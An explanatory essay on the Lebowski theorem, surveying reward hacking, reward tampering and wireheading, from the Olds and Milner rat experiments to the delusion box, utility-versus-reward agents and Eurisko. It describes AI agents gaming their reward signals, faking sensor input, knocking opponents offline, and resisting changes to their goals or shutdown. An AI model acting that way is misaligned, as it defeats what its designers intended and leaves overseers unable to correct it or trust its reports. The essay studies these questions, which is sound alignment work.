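# The Lebowski Theorem: Would a Superintelligent AI Pursue the Goal It Was Given or the Goal Its Designers Meant?

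## What the Lebowski theorem says

The Lebowski theorem is a conjecture about what a very capable artificial intelligence would do once it could interfere with the mechanism that scores it. The German cognitive scientist Joscha Bach stated it on Twitter: no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". A superintelligent AI, in the usual sense, far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Its reward function is the rule that scores what it has done. The blogger Jason Kottke reported the tweet in April 2018 in *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, and Handelman (2018) passed the item on to a network of computer-security blogs in *Joscha Bach, Ph.D., ‘The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence’*.

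The theorem is named after *The Big Lebowski*, the Coen brothers' 1998 comedy about the Dude, an unemployed Californian who would rather go bowling than exert himself. As Kottke explains it, a machine ordered to turn the universe into paperclips would realize how long the job would take and medicate itself until it no longer cared about paperclips.

The word "theorem" is part of the joke. Kottke called the tweet tongue-in-cheek, and it is a single sentence with no definitions or proof. Knill (2018) gave it an entry in *Some Fundamental Theorems in Mathematics*, between Whitney's embedding theorem and Stokes's theorem, after remarking that artificial intelligence has no apparent fundamental theorem. The entry credits the tweet and contains no proof. Knill also changed the wording to "No AI will bother after hacking its own reward function". Bach's sentence is about the choice between doing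 the assigned task and hacking the reward function, whereas Knill adds the prediction that the AI will be idle after the hack.

The idea appeared before the tweet in Stanisław Lem's novel *The Futurological Congress* (1971), which Kottke's post quotes. A fictional textbook in the novel states a law of least resistance for computers, under which a dull machine does its task, while a clever one first considers whether getting out of the task would be easier.

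Bach expanded on the idea in December 2018 in *The Ghost in the Machine*, a talk at the hacker congress 35C3. He suggested that evolution has mostly protected humans from the problem. A monk who meditates for twenty years may learn to generate pleasure without doing any of the things that normally bring it, but the monk has no children, so the ability is not passed on. An engineered mind has no such evolutionary history. Its designers might lock the reward function with cryptography, but when Bach asked whether the lock would hold once the AI could take "a soldering iron to its own brain", he answered, "I'm not sure". He worried that such a system would stop serving the people who built it.

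### Rewards, proxies and hacks

Bach's sentence uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error without being shown the right answer. After the agent acts, it receives a number called the reward signal, and training makes the actions that earned high numbers more likely. The reward function is the rule or device, as actually built, that produces this signal.

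Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use a small example. An agent moves around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. At every time step it receives

reward = (diamonds in the goal area) − (rocks in the goal area).

With two diamonds and one rock in the area, the reward signal at that step is 1. A standard agent of this kind chooses its actions to maximize the expected sum of rewards over all steps. Everitt and colleagues point out that, in practice, the formula is typically a program running on a nearby computer. That computer is a physical object like the rocks, so a capable enough agent could act on it too.

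Such a formula may fail to capture what its designers want. The specified objective is the objective as written down or rewarded, including any flaws, and the intended objective is what the designers wanted. When the intended objective is hard to measure, designers use a proxy, a measurable substitute that may not always match it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose reward depends on how much bleach it uses. Using bleach normally goes along with cleaning, but a robot trying to increase its reward may use more bleach than it needs or pour the bleach down the drain.

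The robot at the drain is reward hacking, which means getting high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward function, without doing what the designers intended. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a formal definition, under which a reward function is hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward, and adds that most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree. One of its examples is a language model that learns to write long explanations because the model scoring it associates length with quality. Current systems reward hack without special training for the task. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), frontier language models given versions of simple grid puzzles collected high visible reward but did poorly on safety objectives that the score left out.

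*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates hacks that exploit a wrong scoring rule from hacks in which the rule is reasonable but a glitch in the environment lets the agent bypass the challenge. Designers repair a bad rule by changing what they reward, and a glitch by fixing the environment, though the boundary between the two kinds of hack is fuzzy.

Reward tampering goes further, because the agent changes the reward function or the reward signal itself. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. An agent that found the bug could set its own score. The bleach robot, by contrast, doesn't change its reward function. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a borderline case, in which a robot rewarded for seeing no mess shuts its eyes. The reward function is intact but receives false information,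 and Everitt and colleagues count interference with that information as tampering too. Many writers use "reward hacking" for all of these cases. Bach fairly clearly meant tampering by "hacking", since his example involves a soldering iron.

### The rats

Wireheading is the extreme case of tampering, in which an agent gives itself maximum reward directly. The word alludes to experiments on rats at McGill University in Montreal, which Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*. The discovery began when an electrode meant for one part of a rat's midbrain landed in a different nerve pathway, according to James Olds's account, which Thompson (1999) reprints in the memoir *James Olds*. Olds gave the rat a mild shock through the electrode whenever it went to corner A of a large box, and it kept going back. By giving it a small shock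 for every step in the right direction, he could then lead the rat to almost any spot he chose.

Olds and Milner next let rats stimulate themselves. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, pressing a lever turned on the current during a three-hour period but did nothing during the thirty minutes that followed, and the experimenters compared how much of each period the rats spent pressing. When the electrode was in the septal area, a region just above the hypothalamus, Olds and Milner judged the stimulation's control over behaviour "extreme, possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward previously used". At some other sites the rats did all they could to avoid the current, and at many it made no difference.

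The first rat given a lever pressed it about once every five seconds. In another test, Olds withheld food from a rat for a day and put it in a T-shaped runway with mash at both ends and stimulation halfway down the right arm. The rat stopped at the halfway point and never reached the food. Everitt and colleagues repeat the common version of the story, in which the rats forgot to eat and sleep. Olds's account supports the part about food, but his animals did sleep. After he cut the current, the rat with the lever pressed it about seven more times and then dozed off.

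The comparison with a superintelligent machine is limited because experimenters installed the wire and the rats discovered its effect by accident. Bach's AI would have to work out in advance that it had something like a wire and what using it would do. Whether the AI used it would then depend on how it evaluated that prospect, which the rats never had to do.

### The paperclip maximiser

A utility function differs from a reward function, though writers often use the terms interchangeably. It ranks states of the world, and the agent itself uses this ranking to choose among actions. The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser from Bostrom's (2003) *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an imagined superintelligence whose only goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible, perhaps because well-meaning programmers made a mistake. It resists any attempt to change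 the goal, and it turns first the Earth and then increasing portions of space into paperclip factories.

This machine ranks a world with more paperclips above a world with fewer, and a memory cell that reads "one trillion" is not a paperclip. Bach's tweet, which Kottke presented as an answer to Bostrom, answers him only if the machine chooses based on a signal that represents paperclips rather than on the paperclips themselves. Bostrom had argued in the same paper that a machine with a clear top goal would refuse to change it, and much of the dispute over Bach's sentence is about which agents that argument applies to.

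### Menezes and the sliding blocks

Two years before the tweet, Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, had argued for much the same conclusion with a worked example. It is the familiar puzzle with eight numbered tiles and one gap on a three-by-three grid, in which the player slides the tiles into order. A program searches through possible sequences of moves and scores each state S, reached after n steps, by

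u(S) = 100 − n if the tiles are in order, and u(S) = −n if they are not.

The deduction of n rules out needless moves. From Menezes's starting position the shortest solution takes two moves, so the best honest score is 98. He then adds a branch to the search tree in which the program rewrites its own utility function to a constant:

u′(S) = ∞, whatever the state of the grid.

No arrangement of tiles can beat that. The program takes the branch, leaves the puzzle unsolved and becomes inert. Menezes doesn't specify how it would do the rewriting, but mentions methods ranging from editing its own code to manipulating people.

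Menezes took the result to hold for any superintelligence that people design. A superintelligence can by definition get past whatever protection they put around its utility function, so sooner or later it rewrites the function and stops. He exempted evolved systems, because selection removes those that fail to persist. He concluded that better protection makes a designed superintelligence more dangerous, because it widens the range of ability in which the machine is cleverer than its makers but cannot yet get past the protection, and gives it more opportunity to start an evolutionary process of its own.

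The comparison of 98 with infinity needs defending. It works only if the program counts the number that the rewritten function will return. Under the original function, a grid still out of order is worth −n no matter how the program has edited itself. Menezes's conclusion requires the program to count the rewritten function's number, but he does not argue for this. He may have seen no need to, because his "utility function" is partly a reward function in the sense used above. He remarks that designers typically treat it as a feature of the environment, which the agent can query but not control.

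### Two claims under one name

People who invoke the theorem may mean either of two things. One is a forecast that an advanced agent will do little harm because it will take the easiest route to reward, which is tampering with the reward itself. This can be called the harmlessness claim. *The Lebowski Theorem*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong that sets out the case without endorsing it, lists some easy routes, including bribing a person to change the source code and firing gamma rays at the memory that holds the score. A machine able to kill everyone to make more paperclips could presumably do one of these things faster and with better odds than it could carry out that plan.

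A commenter on the post objects that "bother" and "harder" are strange words, and asks whether the argument assumes a lazy AI. This seems right as a criticism of the wording. Effort counts against a plan only if the objective includes a penalty for it, like the −n in Menezes's puzzle, or if the longer plan brings delay or a greater risk of failure.

The other claim, the given-goal claim, is that an agent whose reward depends on a proxy has no reason to swap that specified objective for the one its designers intended, even if it fully understands what they intended. The bleach robot might be able to explain in detail why people like clean offices, but its reward would still come from the bleach. According to the LessWrong post, defenders of the theorem think that people who expect otherwise are projecting human attitudes onto a machine. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives an engineer's version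 of the claim, saying that the trained policy "optimizes the reward actually implemented, not the intent imagined by the designer". This version is weaker because it describes what training pushes towards rather than a finished agent's reasons.

The given-goal claim is the main subject here because it bears directly on whether a superintelligent AI would pursue the goal it was given or the goal its designers meant. Neither claim entails the other. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser fits the given-goal claim because it pursues the objective its programmers wrote and sets aside what they meant. It is also a counterexample to the harmlessness claim, since it never tampers with its own scoring and consumes the Earth. Now suppose that every advanced agent did tamper and then sat quietly at maximum reward. The harmlessness claim would be true, but those agents might still have had a reason to pursue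 the intended objective, just as a novelist who takes opium instead of finishing a book may have had an excellent reason to finish it.

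## Why some agents would refuse to tamper and others would not

The usual reply to the Lebowski theorem is that an agent able to predict the results of tampering would see that tampering does nothing for its goal, and would leave its reward function alone. *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2013) reviewed the literature five years before Bach's tweet and reported that researchers had come to agree on this, though Yampolskiy himself considered the problem unsolved. The reply is right about some agents and wrong about others, depending on what they maximize. Greater intelligence doesn't turn one sort of agent into the other.

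### The chess machine

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the best-known version of the refusal argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless their designers counteract them. One drive is to protect the utility function from being changed or fooled.

His example is a chess machine whose utility function is the total number of games it will win in the future. The machine tracks its wins with a counter in its memory. It could imitate the rats at McGill by raising the counter without playing any chess, but Omohundro argues that it would not:

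1. The machine chooses among actions by predicting what each would lead to and scoring the prediction with its present utility function.
2. That function counts games won. The counter only records them.
3. The machine has a model of the world, with itself in it, that represents "games of chess" and "winning" correctly.
4. In this model, raising the counter wins no games. A machine that took up the habit would also spend its time on the counter, and so would win fewer games than before.
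5. Raising the counter therefore scores worse than playing, and the machine plays. For the same reason, it will work to prevent anything else from giving it the habit.

The conclusion follows from the earlier steps, but steps 2 and 3 are not true of every chess machine. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) said that the danger of wireheading "depends very critically on exactly how you formulate your utility function". A machine told to "make this register as big as possible" does not need to play chess, but Omohundro thought the problem would not arise if the designers instead wrote down what they want to happen in the world.

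A machine that cares about the win counter in its register could also arise without anyone designing it that way. Omohundro imagines a chess machine that evolved without access to its own internals. As long as only a win could raise the counter, maximizing the counter meant winning games, so evolution could easily have produced a machine that valued the counter itself. Once such a machine gains access to its memory, it will raise the counter directly, which is the correct decision by its own utility function. Omohundro uses the case to explain why people are vulnerable to drugs. He sees pleasure as a signal for what people really want, and drugs can produce the signal without the thing it stands for.

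Ten years before Bach's tweet, Omohundro argued that a machine that maximizes the value in a register would tamper with it, as Bach later claimed, but that a machine that maximizes wins would not.

### Gandhi's pill

A 2011 passage by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on the risks of AI, illustrates step 1. In the passage, which Yampolskiy quotes, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi does not want anyone to die, so if he correctly predicts that the pill would make him more likely to kill, he refuses it. He might be content with his new desires after taking the pill, but hePakes the decision based on his current ones. Yudkowsky draws from this a "folk theorem" that, under ordinary circumstances, rational agents modify themselves only in ways that preserve their utility functions.

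Omohundro lists some unusual circumstances in which an agent might change its own utility function. In the lecture he mentions an agent whose utility function is the total time for which its own stored utility function has the value zero. Such an agent does best by rewriting the function. An agent short of memory might delete parts of a very large utility function if it expects never to use them. An agent facing an enemy might add a term that values revenge, even revenge that would leave it worse off, and then let the enemy see it, because a visible commitment to retaliate can deter an attack. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds some desperate cases. A system that has become very poor might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might accept new goals that keep part of its old ones to avoid destruction.

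In all these cases the agent still judges a change by its present utility function. The poor system sells part of its goals because it expects to achieve more of them with the money than without it. None of these agents accepts a change for the sake of the higher number the new function would return. Menezes's sliding-block program does accept changes for that reason, so his conclusion does not apply to the kind of agent Omohundro describes.

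The reasoning behind Gandhi's refusal, which people often cite against the Lebowski theorem, protects whatever goal an agent already has. The evolved chess machine cares about its counter. Suppose someone offers it a pill that would make it care about chess instead. It predicts that it would then play honest games and that the counter would rise much more slowly than if it edited the memory, so it refuses for the same reason as Gandhi. The folk theorem therefore implies that an agent that wants reward will try to keep wanting it, and cannot by itself show that an agent will want anything else.

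Yampolskiy raises another objection, that Gandhi must be able to predict the pill's effects. A real agent would not be told what a pill does. If it judged proposed changes to itself correctly 99% of the time, it would still get one in a hundred wrong. Yampolskiy concludes that a machine making trillions of decisions per second would go astray as soon as someone turned it on.

Small error rates add up. At 99% accuracy, the chance of making 500 independent decisions without a mistake is below 1%. But very few of a machine's trillions of decisions would be about rewriting its utility function, and an agent that knows its predictions are unreliable can leave the function alone when in doubt, as Gandhi could decline every unlabelled pill. Such mistakes would also change the utility function in no particular direction, so they are a reason to worry that a self-modifying machine's goals will drift,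 which is a different concern from Bach's.

Yampolskiy also suggests that an agent that fully understood its own design might realize that its overall aim was to fulfil goals in general, and might then switch to easier ones. An agent that valued fulfilling goals in general would prefer easy ones, but Omohundro's machine has a different utility function. It values winning games, and it could understand its own circuits completely without acquiring a second aim.

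### Two agents with the same beliefs

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe Omohundro's arguments as intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical. However, Everitt and Hutter (2016) make the point about tampering precise with two definitions in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*.

In the simplest setting, an agent takes one action and receives one reward. The action a leads to a state of the world s, which includes the chess board and the agent's own sensors. A judge looks at the board and issues an honest reward, which reaches the agent through its sensors. If the agent has rigged them to report a win, it receives the reward for a win whatever the judge decided.

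The agent has two sets of beliefs. B(s | a) is the probability it assigns to ending up in state s if it takes action a, and B(r | s) is the probability it assigns to receiving reward r in state s. A reward maximiser is an agent that chooses the action with the highest expected reward:

value of a = the sum, over all s and r, of B(s | a) × B(r | s) × r.

A utility agent chooses the action that leads to the best expected state, as scored by its utility function u:

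value of a = the sum, over all s, of B(s | a) × u(s).

Because the reward r does not appear in the second formula, Everitt and Hutter find it easy to believe that the utility agent would not tamper.

Suppose a chess agent wins 70% of its games when it plays honestly. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, both as reward and as utility. The agent can instead spend the game rigging its sensor. It will then certainly lose, but the sensor will certainly report a win.

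| Action | What happens | Probability | Reward received | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play | Wins, sensor reports a win | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Play | Loses, sensor reports a loss | 0.3 | −1 | −1 |
| Tamper | Loses, sensor reports a win | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Playing is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4 to either agent. Tampering is worth 1 to the reward maximiser and −1 to the utility agent, so the reward maximiser tampers and the utility agent plays.

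Both agents used the same probabilities, so the reward maximiser predicts as well as the utility agent does that it will lose the game. Its formula includes the lost game as part of the state s but attaches no value to it. The LessWrong post *The Lebowski Theorem* summarizes the refusal argument as saying that an advanced agent will understand its situation well enough to know that tampering "shouldn't count". This summary makes refusal sound like a matter of insight, which invites the fair objection that an agent may know it is cheating and not care. Omohundro's argument does not need an agent that cares about fairness, because the utility function in his machine never measured the counter.

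With the same numbers, Bach's word "harder" is better read as "less likely to succeed" than as "more effort". Suppose an attempt to rig the sensor succeeds with probability p, and the agent receives −1 if it fails. Tampering then has an expected reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and playing honestly has an expected reward of 2 × 0.7 − 1. The reward maximiser therefore tampers when p is above 0.7, which is its chance of winning honestly. If it won 99% of its games, it would tamper only if the hack were more than 99% likely to work. The utility agent would not tamper at any value of p, since even a perfect hack loses the game.

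It also matters that the agent in this example has to give up a game to tamper. If it could rig the sensor and still play its usual chess, the reward maximiser would receive 1 however the game went, and would have no reason to play well. The utility agent would get 0.4 with or without the rigged sensor, so the formula gives it no reason not to rig it. It refuses in the example only because tampering means sacrificing the game. Over a series of games it would have a practical reason to leave the sensor alone, because an agent that can't tell what is on the board will play badly.

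Everitt and Hutter compare the two agents to people deciding whether to enter the experience machine that the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined in 1974. The machine gives its user the most pleasant delusions but makes that person useless to the real world. A reward maximiser would enter it and a utility agent would not.

An agent that refuses to tamper is harder to build, because somebody has to write its utility function u and the agent has to be able to apply u to its own internal picture of the world. That is easy enough for the final position of a chess game, but nobody knows how to do it for a goal like making humans happy. If the agent is a neural network, the designers may not even be able to read its internal picture. A reward maximiser is far more convenient, since its supervisor only has to hand out reward when satisfied with the results. Everitt and Hutter propose an agent that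 learns its utility function from rewards, which is meant to keep this convenience while avoiding tampering.

### The delusion box

The chess example assumes that the agent knows about the hack and that it either maximizes reward or has a utility function over states. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) had already considered agents that must discover the hack for themselves, including some that have no reward signal. These agents are based on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience. No computer could run AIXI, but its behaviour gives some idea of how agents would behave as they became more capable.

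Ring and Orseau put a device called the delusion box between the agent and the world. At each step, the agent acts on the world and sends the box a small program. The box runs the program on the observation the world produces and gives the agent the result. At the start the program passes observations through unchanged, but the agent may replace it with any other, including one that ignores the world and always outputs the same thing. The box stands for anything in reality that would let an agent control its own inputs, such as access to the hardware that delivers its reward.

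They gave the box to four agents, which differ in what they try to maximize.

The reward maximiser receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. It programs the box to make the reward 1 every time. The only question is how sure it must be that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if the box exists but it does not use it. Trying the box is worth more than P × 1, because the agent gets the full reward if the box is there and, at worst, nothing if it isn't. Leaving the box alone is worth less than P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, which generously allows that without a box honest behaviour might earn the maximum. The agent will certainly use the box once

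P > P × r̄ + (1 − P), which rearranges to P > 1/(2 − r̄).

If honest work earns an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or two thirds. At an average of 0.9, it is about 91%, so an agent that is already doing well needs stronger evidence before this argument shows that it will tamper. The true threshold may be much lower. If the agent lost no reward by trying a box that turned out not to exist, any chance of a box would make the attempt worthwhile whenever honest work earned less than the maximum.

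The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal. It gets a utility of 1, once, when it reaches its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. It judges whether it has reached the goal from its observations, so it can program the box to show it the shortest series of observations that would count as success. If the honest route takes ten steps and the fake takes three, the agent will use the box if it thinks the box has more than a 1/2⁷ chance of existing, which is less than 1%.

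The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It learns that the box exists before it learns how the rest of the world works, because the box's existence is a simpler fact and takes fewer wrong predictions to learn. From then on it has the box produce perfectly predictable observations, since real ones could only cause it further mistakes.

The knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, values observations that it could not have predicted, because it tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. It learns nothing about its environment from output that it programmed the box to produce. Ring and Orseau conclude that an ideal agent of this kind, one that already knows its environment, will not consistently use the box, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They call their results "statements" supported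 by "arguments", and reserve the word "theorem" for more rigorous work.

So of the four agents, only the one that wants information about the world behaves as its designers intended. This is of limited use to a designer who wants an agent that can play chess, let alone one that can cure a disease. Among the three that use the box, the reward maximiser changes one number and can still see everything else, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their view of the world with a false one. Ring and Orseau think these two resemble human drug users more closely than the reward maximiser does.

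The goal-seeking agent is the most instructive for the dispute over Bach's sentence. It has a utility function and a definite goal, and it tampers even though it receives no reward. A chess machine whose goal is to see a board on which it has won can meet that goal by looking at a picture of such a board. Everitt and Hutter's second formula protects against tampering only because u takes states of the world as input rather than observations.

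Daniel Dewey thought that a utility function over observations could be made safe. In a 2011 passage that Yampolskiy reproduces, Dewey points out that an agent that tampers with its sensors will leave evidence of this in its own history. A properly designed utility function would account for that evidence and stop relying on the sensors. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent cannot do this because its utility function takes only observations as input. It omits the agent's actions, including programming the box, which Dewey's function would include. His answer therefore seems right in principle, but the designer must still write a function that recognizes every way of corrupting a sensor, which is most of the original problem.

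Forbidding bad rewrites does not help either. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including its utility function, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to its current utility function. This meets Gandhi's standard. Ring and Orseau remark in a footnote that it would not keep an agent away from the delusion box. The agent can leave its utility function untouched and change the function's inputs.

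### A reward maximiser with something to lose

None of these agents risks anything by using the box. Ring and Orseau next let the environment read and overwrite the agent's program. The agent can then in effect die, if the environment replaces its program with one that has other aims.

They work through a simple case in which the running program is either the original reward maximiser or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output zero. The box can alter the reward without hiding the rest of the observation, so the reward maximiser can give itself full reward and still watch for danger. Its best policy is to set the reward to 1 at every step, which it receives as long as its program survives. The reward falls to 0 once the simpleton takes over.

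An agent whose only goal is to survive has a utility of 1 when its program is the original one and 0 otherwise. In this setting, a reward maximiser that controls its own reward receives the same number as the survival agent in every situation that can arise, and both look equally far into the future. They therefore choose the same actions.

The argument applies to an ideal agent that knows its environment, in a world with only two possible programs. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to assume that a learning agent would come to behave the same way, and that the result has a more general meaning for real agents with access to something like the box. Their result is quite different from Menezes's prediction that the machine would become inert. His program gives itself a score of infinity that nothing can later reduce. Ring and Orseau's agent has to collect its reward again at each step, so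 it still has something to protect after it gains control of the box.

An agent whose goal is survival may be unwilling to explore. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, and then restores it. Once a survival agent has experienced this enough times, it never takes the action again, so it will never find out if the danger later disappears.

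The goal-seeking agent faces a harder choice, because faking achievement of its goal means giving up accurate observations that it may need to stay alive. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might first find safety by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats before using the box. It might also pursue its goal honestly, if that is not too dangerous. The knowledge-seeking agent still avoids the box but becomes more timid.

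### Goals about a model of the world

In 2012, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a solution to the delusion box that he called model-based utility functions. The agent uses its observations to build a model of its environment, and the utility function scores the states that the model describes. If the agent has lost a game but programs the box to show it a winning position, the model contains both the lost game and a box displaying a win, and the utility function scores the lost game. Everitt and Hutter took their utility agent from this proposal. In another passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Hibbard conceded that under this approach the utility function no longer has a simple mathematical expression.

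In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) accepts Ring and Orseau's result for reward maximisers. He considers the analogy between these agents and the rat exact, because the delusion box increases the agent's reward as the lever increased the rat's. Agents without a reward signal have no exact counterpart to the rat's wire, but he thinks the box is a natural way to extend the idea to them, and by that test his own agents do not wirehead. He supports this with his own motives, writing that he does not become a methamphetamine addict because he predicts from his model of the world that the drug would make him stop valuing his health and his relations with his wife and others close to him, and he values these things now.

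This is Gandhi's reasoning applied to a real drug. It shows that a mind can work this way, but many people do become addicts. Yampolskiy's explanation is that people have no explicit reward function and choose their goals more or less arbitrarily, so for someone without a goal they care about, wireheading is as good as anything else. If he is right, human behaviour is weak evidence for either side, because both are arguing about machines with definite objectives.

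Hibbard's agent also needs an accurate model. He does not see this as a special weakness, because an agent with a bad model has more urgent problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die trying to dry his hair. This argument covers gross errors, but a small error could still be enough to lead the agent to tamper. While a chess agent is learning, the position on the board and the sensor's report of it nearly always agree, so its model might end up with one variable that stands for both. If the designers labeled that variable "win" and connected it to the utility function, they could not tell from the agent's play whether it was pursuing victory or reports of victory until it found a way to get one without the other.

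Tomasik (2014) is more cautious than Hibbard. He accepts that even agents with goals about the external world can fake their signals, but expects many not to, because they don't know how or because they realize it would defeat their current goals. He calls the argument speculative and says experience with real AI systems may prove it wrong.

### Cheating by the parts

All these arguments treat the agent as a single decision-maker. A machine with many components could have a utility function that strongly disfavors tampering and still contain parts that tamper. Yampolskiy looked for historical cases of wireheading in machines and found two, both in Eurisko. Doug Lenat developed this program in the late 1970s to make discoveries by revising its own rules and goals.

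Eurisko rated its rules by how often they contributed to good results. One rule did nothing except search for highly rated rules and list itself as one of their proposers. It appeared to be partly responsible for everything good that happened, so its own rating rose. On other occasions Lenat left the program running overnight and found it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its standards to count avoiding errors as highly as making discoveries, and had then avoided errors by doing nothing. Lenat's solution was to put the code that assigned rewards where Eurisko couldn't modify it.

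Unlike the agent in Omohundro's first step, Eurisko evidently did not test a proposed change to its standards against the standards it already had, or it would have rejected the one that stopped all discovery. The rule that took credit for other rules' work is more troubling for the refusal argument, because a component can do this even in a machine that would never choose it as a whole. *Superintelligence and wireheading*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues more generally that a utility agent may wirehead if some of its parts become much more capable while the agent as a whole does not. Omohundro expected advanced systems to need internal "police forces" to stop their own parts from counterfeiting success, and added that something would have to keep those forces honest too.

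### Different machines under the same description

Suppose a robot's designers say it maximizes blue. This could describe a robot that receives reward for each blue pixel in its camera image. Such a robot will hold a blue screen in front of the lens and try to stop anyone from removing it. It could also describe a robot that looks for blue objects in its model of the world and acts to increase their number. For this robot, the screen is just one more blue object, and keeping it in front of the lens only makes it harder to find other objects and paint them blue.

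The second robot knows its built-in utility function and uses it to judge every plan, including plans to alter the function. The first robot's reward function is part of its surroundings, so the robot has to learn from experience what produces its rewards, and it treats the mechanism as one more thing its actions can affect. Gandhi's reasoning cannot make this robot pursue blue objects, because it has no utility function that values them. A robot with a built-in utility function would still hold up the screen if its designer had written the function to count blue pixels in the camera image.

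Even the first robot would turn down some kinds of tampering. It is willing to fake its reward, but it would not edit its own forecasts to become certain of receiving maximum reward for ever. It has to evaluate that plan with its current forecasts, according to which holding up the screen would bring it closer to the reward but becoming certain of the reward would not. So a reward maximiser will seize control of its reward signal but refuse to corrupt its beliefs or take a pill that changes what it maximises.

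Much of the argument over the Lebowski theorem is between people who have different kinds of agent in mind. Hein de Haan's Towards Data Science article *Refutation of The Lebowski Theorem of Artificial Superintelligence* begins with a paperclip maximiser that has "a reward function that gives it higher rewards for higher numbers of paperclips". De Haan measures the machine's intelligence by its ability to maximize that function. The function could be a device that counts paperclips and sends the machine a signal, or the machine's own ranking of possible futures. Bach's prediction is reasonable only if the function is a device of that kind.

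A utility agent that refuses to tamper may still resist its designers. Omohundro argues that the chess robot would resist a change to its utility function that made it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

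## Why the intended goal has no special standing

An agent that leaves its reward function alone may still do something its designers never wanted. The refusal argument works for an agent whose utility function refers to the outside world, but it doesn't show that the function refers to the right part of the world. Defenders of the Lebowski theorem make this point in the LessWrong post *The Lebowski Theorem*.

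Defenders of the theorem object that it is "pure anthropic projection" to expect an AI to prefer its "real" goal when its designers reward it for a proxy. Suppose the designers give a chess machine a function that decides who won each game and a counter that records its wins, then ask it to win as many games as possible by that definition. The machine may understand chess well enough to know when it is exploiting the definition. The defenders see no reason for it to care, and they expect it to keep the designers' definition even if its own understanding of the game would supply a better one.

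In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) borrows an example of this kind of projection from Yudkowsky. The covers of old science fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist probably never asked whether a giant insect would find her attractive. Her attractiveness seemed to be a property of the woman herself, but it depended on the minds of the artist and the readers. Someone who calls the designers' goal "the real one" may be making a similar mistake, since whether the machine pursues that goal depends on the machine, not on how real the goal seems to the designers.

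### The argument in steps

The defenders' objection takes up only a few conversational sentences in the post. Spelled out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent chooses among actions by the objective it has.
2. What its designers intended is a fact about them, and the agent can come to know it.
3. Knowing a fact gives the agent no motive unless its objective refers to that fact or the fact helps it achieve the objective.
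4. So where the agent's own objective and the designers' intention call for different actions, the agent follows its own objective.

The third premise allows an agent to take a great interest in what its designers meant, but only for as long as that interest is useful. For example, if the designers can switch the agent off, it has reason to learn what they would object to.

The argument also does not establish where the agent's objective came from. There are reasons to doubt that training with reward produces an agent that wants what the designers rewarded. If training produced an agent with a different objective, the same reasoning would show that the agent follows that objective, and the specified objective would have no more standing than the intended one.

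### Three meanings of "the real objective"

Suppose the chess machine plays online. Its designers count a game as won if the opponent is checkmated, resigns, runs out of time or loses the connection. They add the last condition so that players cannot avoid a loss by disconnecting. This works well until the machine learns to knock opponents offline, because those games also count as wins.

The machine's "real objective" could mean the number the code produces, the events in the world its utility function refers to, or what the designers wanted. Suppose it has time for 100 games and wins 70% of those it plays honestly.

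| What the machine does | Number on the counter | Games that meet the written definition | Games won by playing chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays honestly | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Disconnects every opponent | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Spends the time editing the counter | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |

A machine that maximizes the number on the counter will edit the counter. Like Omohundro's chess machine, a utility agent that values games meeting the written definition gains nothing from a false count, but it will disconnect every opponent. Only a machine with the designers' own goal will play chess.

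The utility agent does everything the refusal argument predicts. It would even resist designers who tried to delete the condition about lost connections, so it protects their mistake along with the rest of its utility function.

The defenders are therefore right that the machine has no reason to correct the definition. It doesn't follow that it will edit the counter.

The defenders also object that the refusal argument makes alignment, the task of giving AI systems the goals people want them to have, look both extremely hard and extremely easy. If a machine understands winning so well that it rejects every sophisticated way of cheating, it should also understand an instruction to avoid endangering humanity and to ask when in doubt. If designers can't encode that instruction reliably, it is odd to assume they can encode "winning a game of chess". The post includes a reply from the other side's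 perspective, which is that designers will have many chances to get a safeguard wrong and one failure could be catastrophic.
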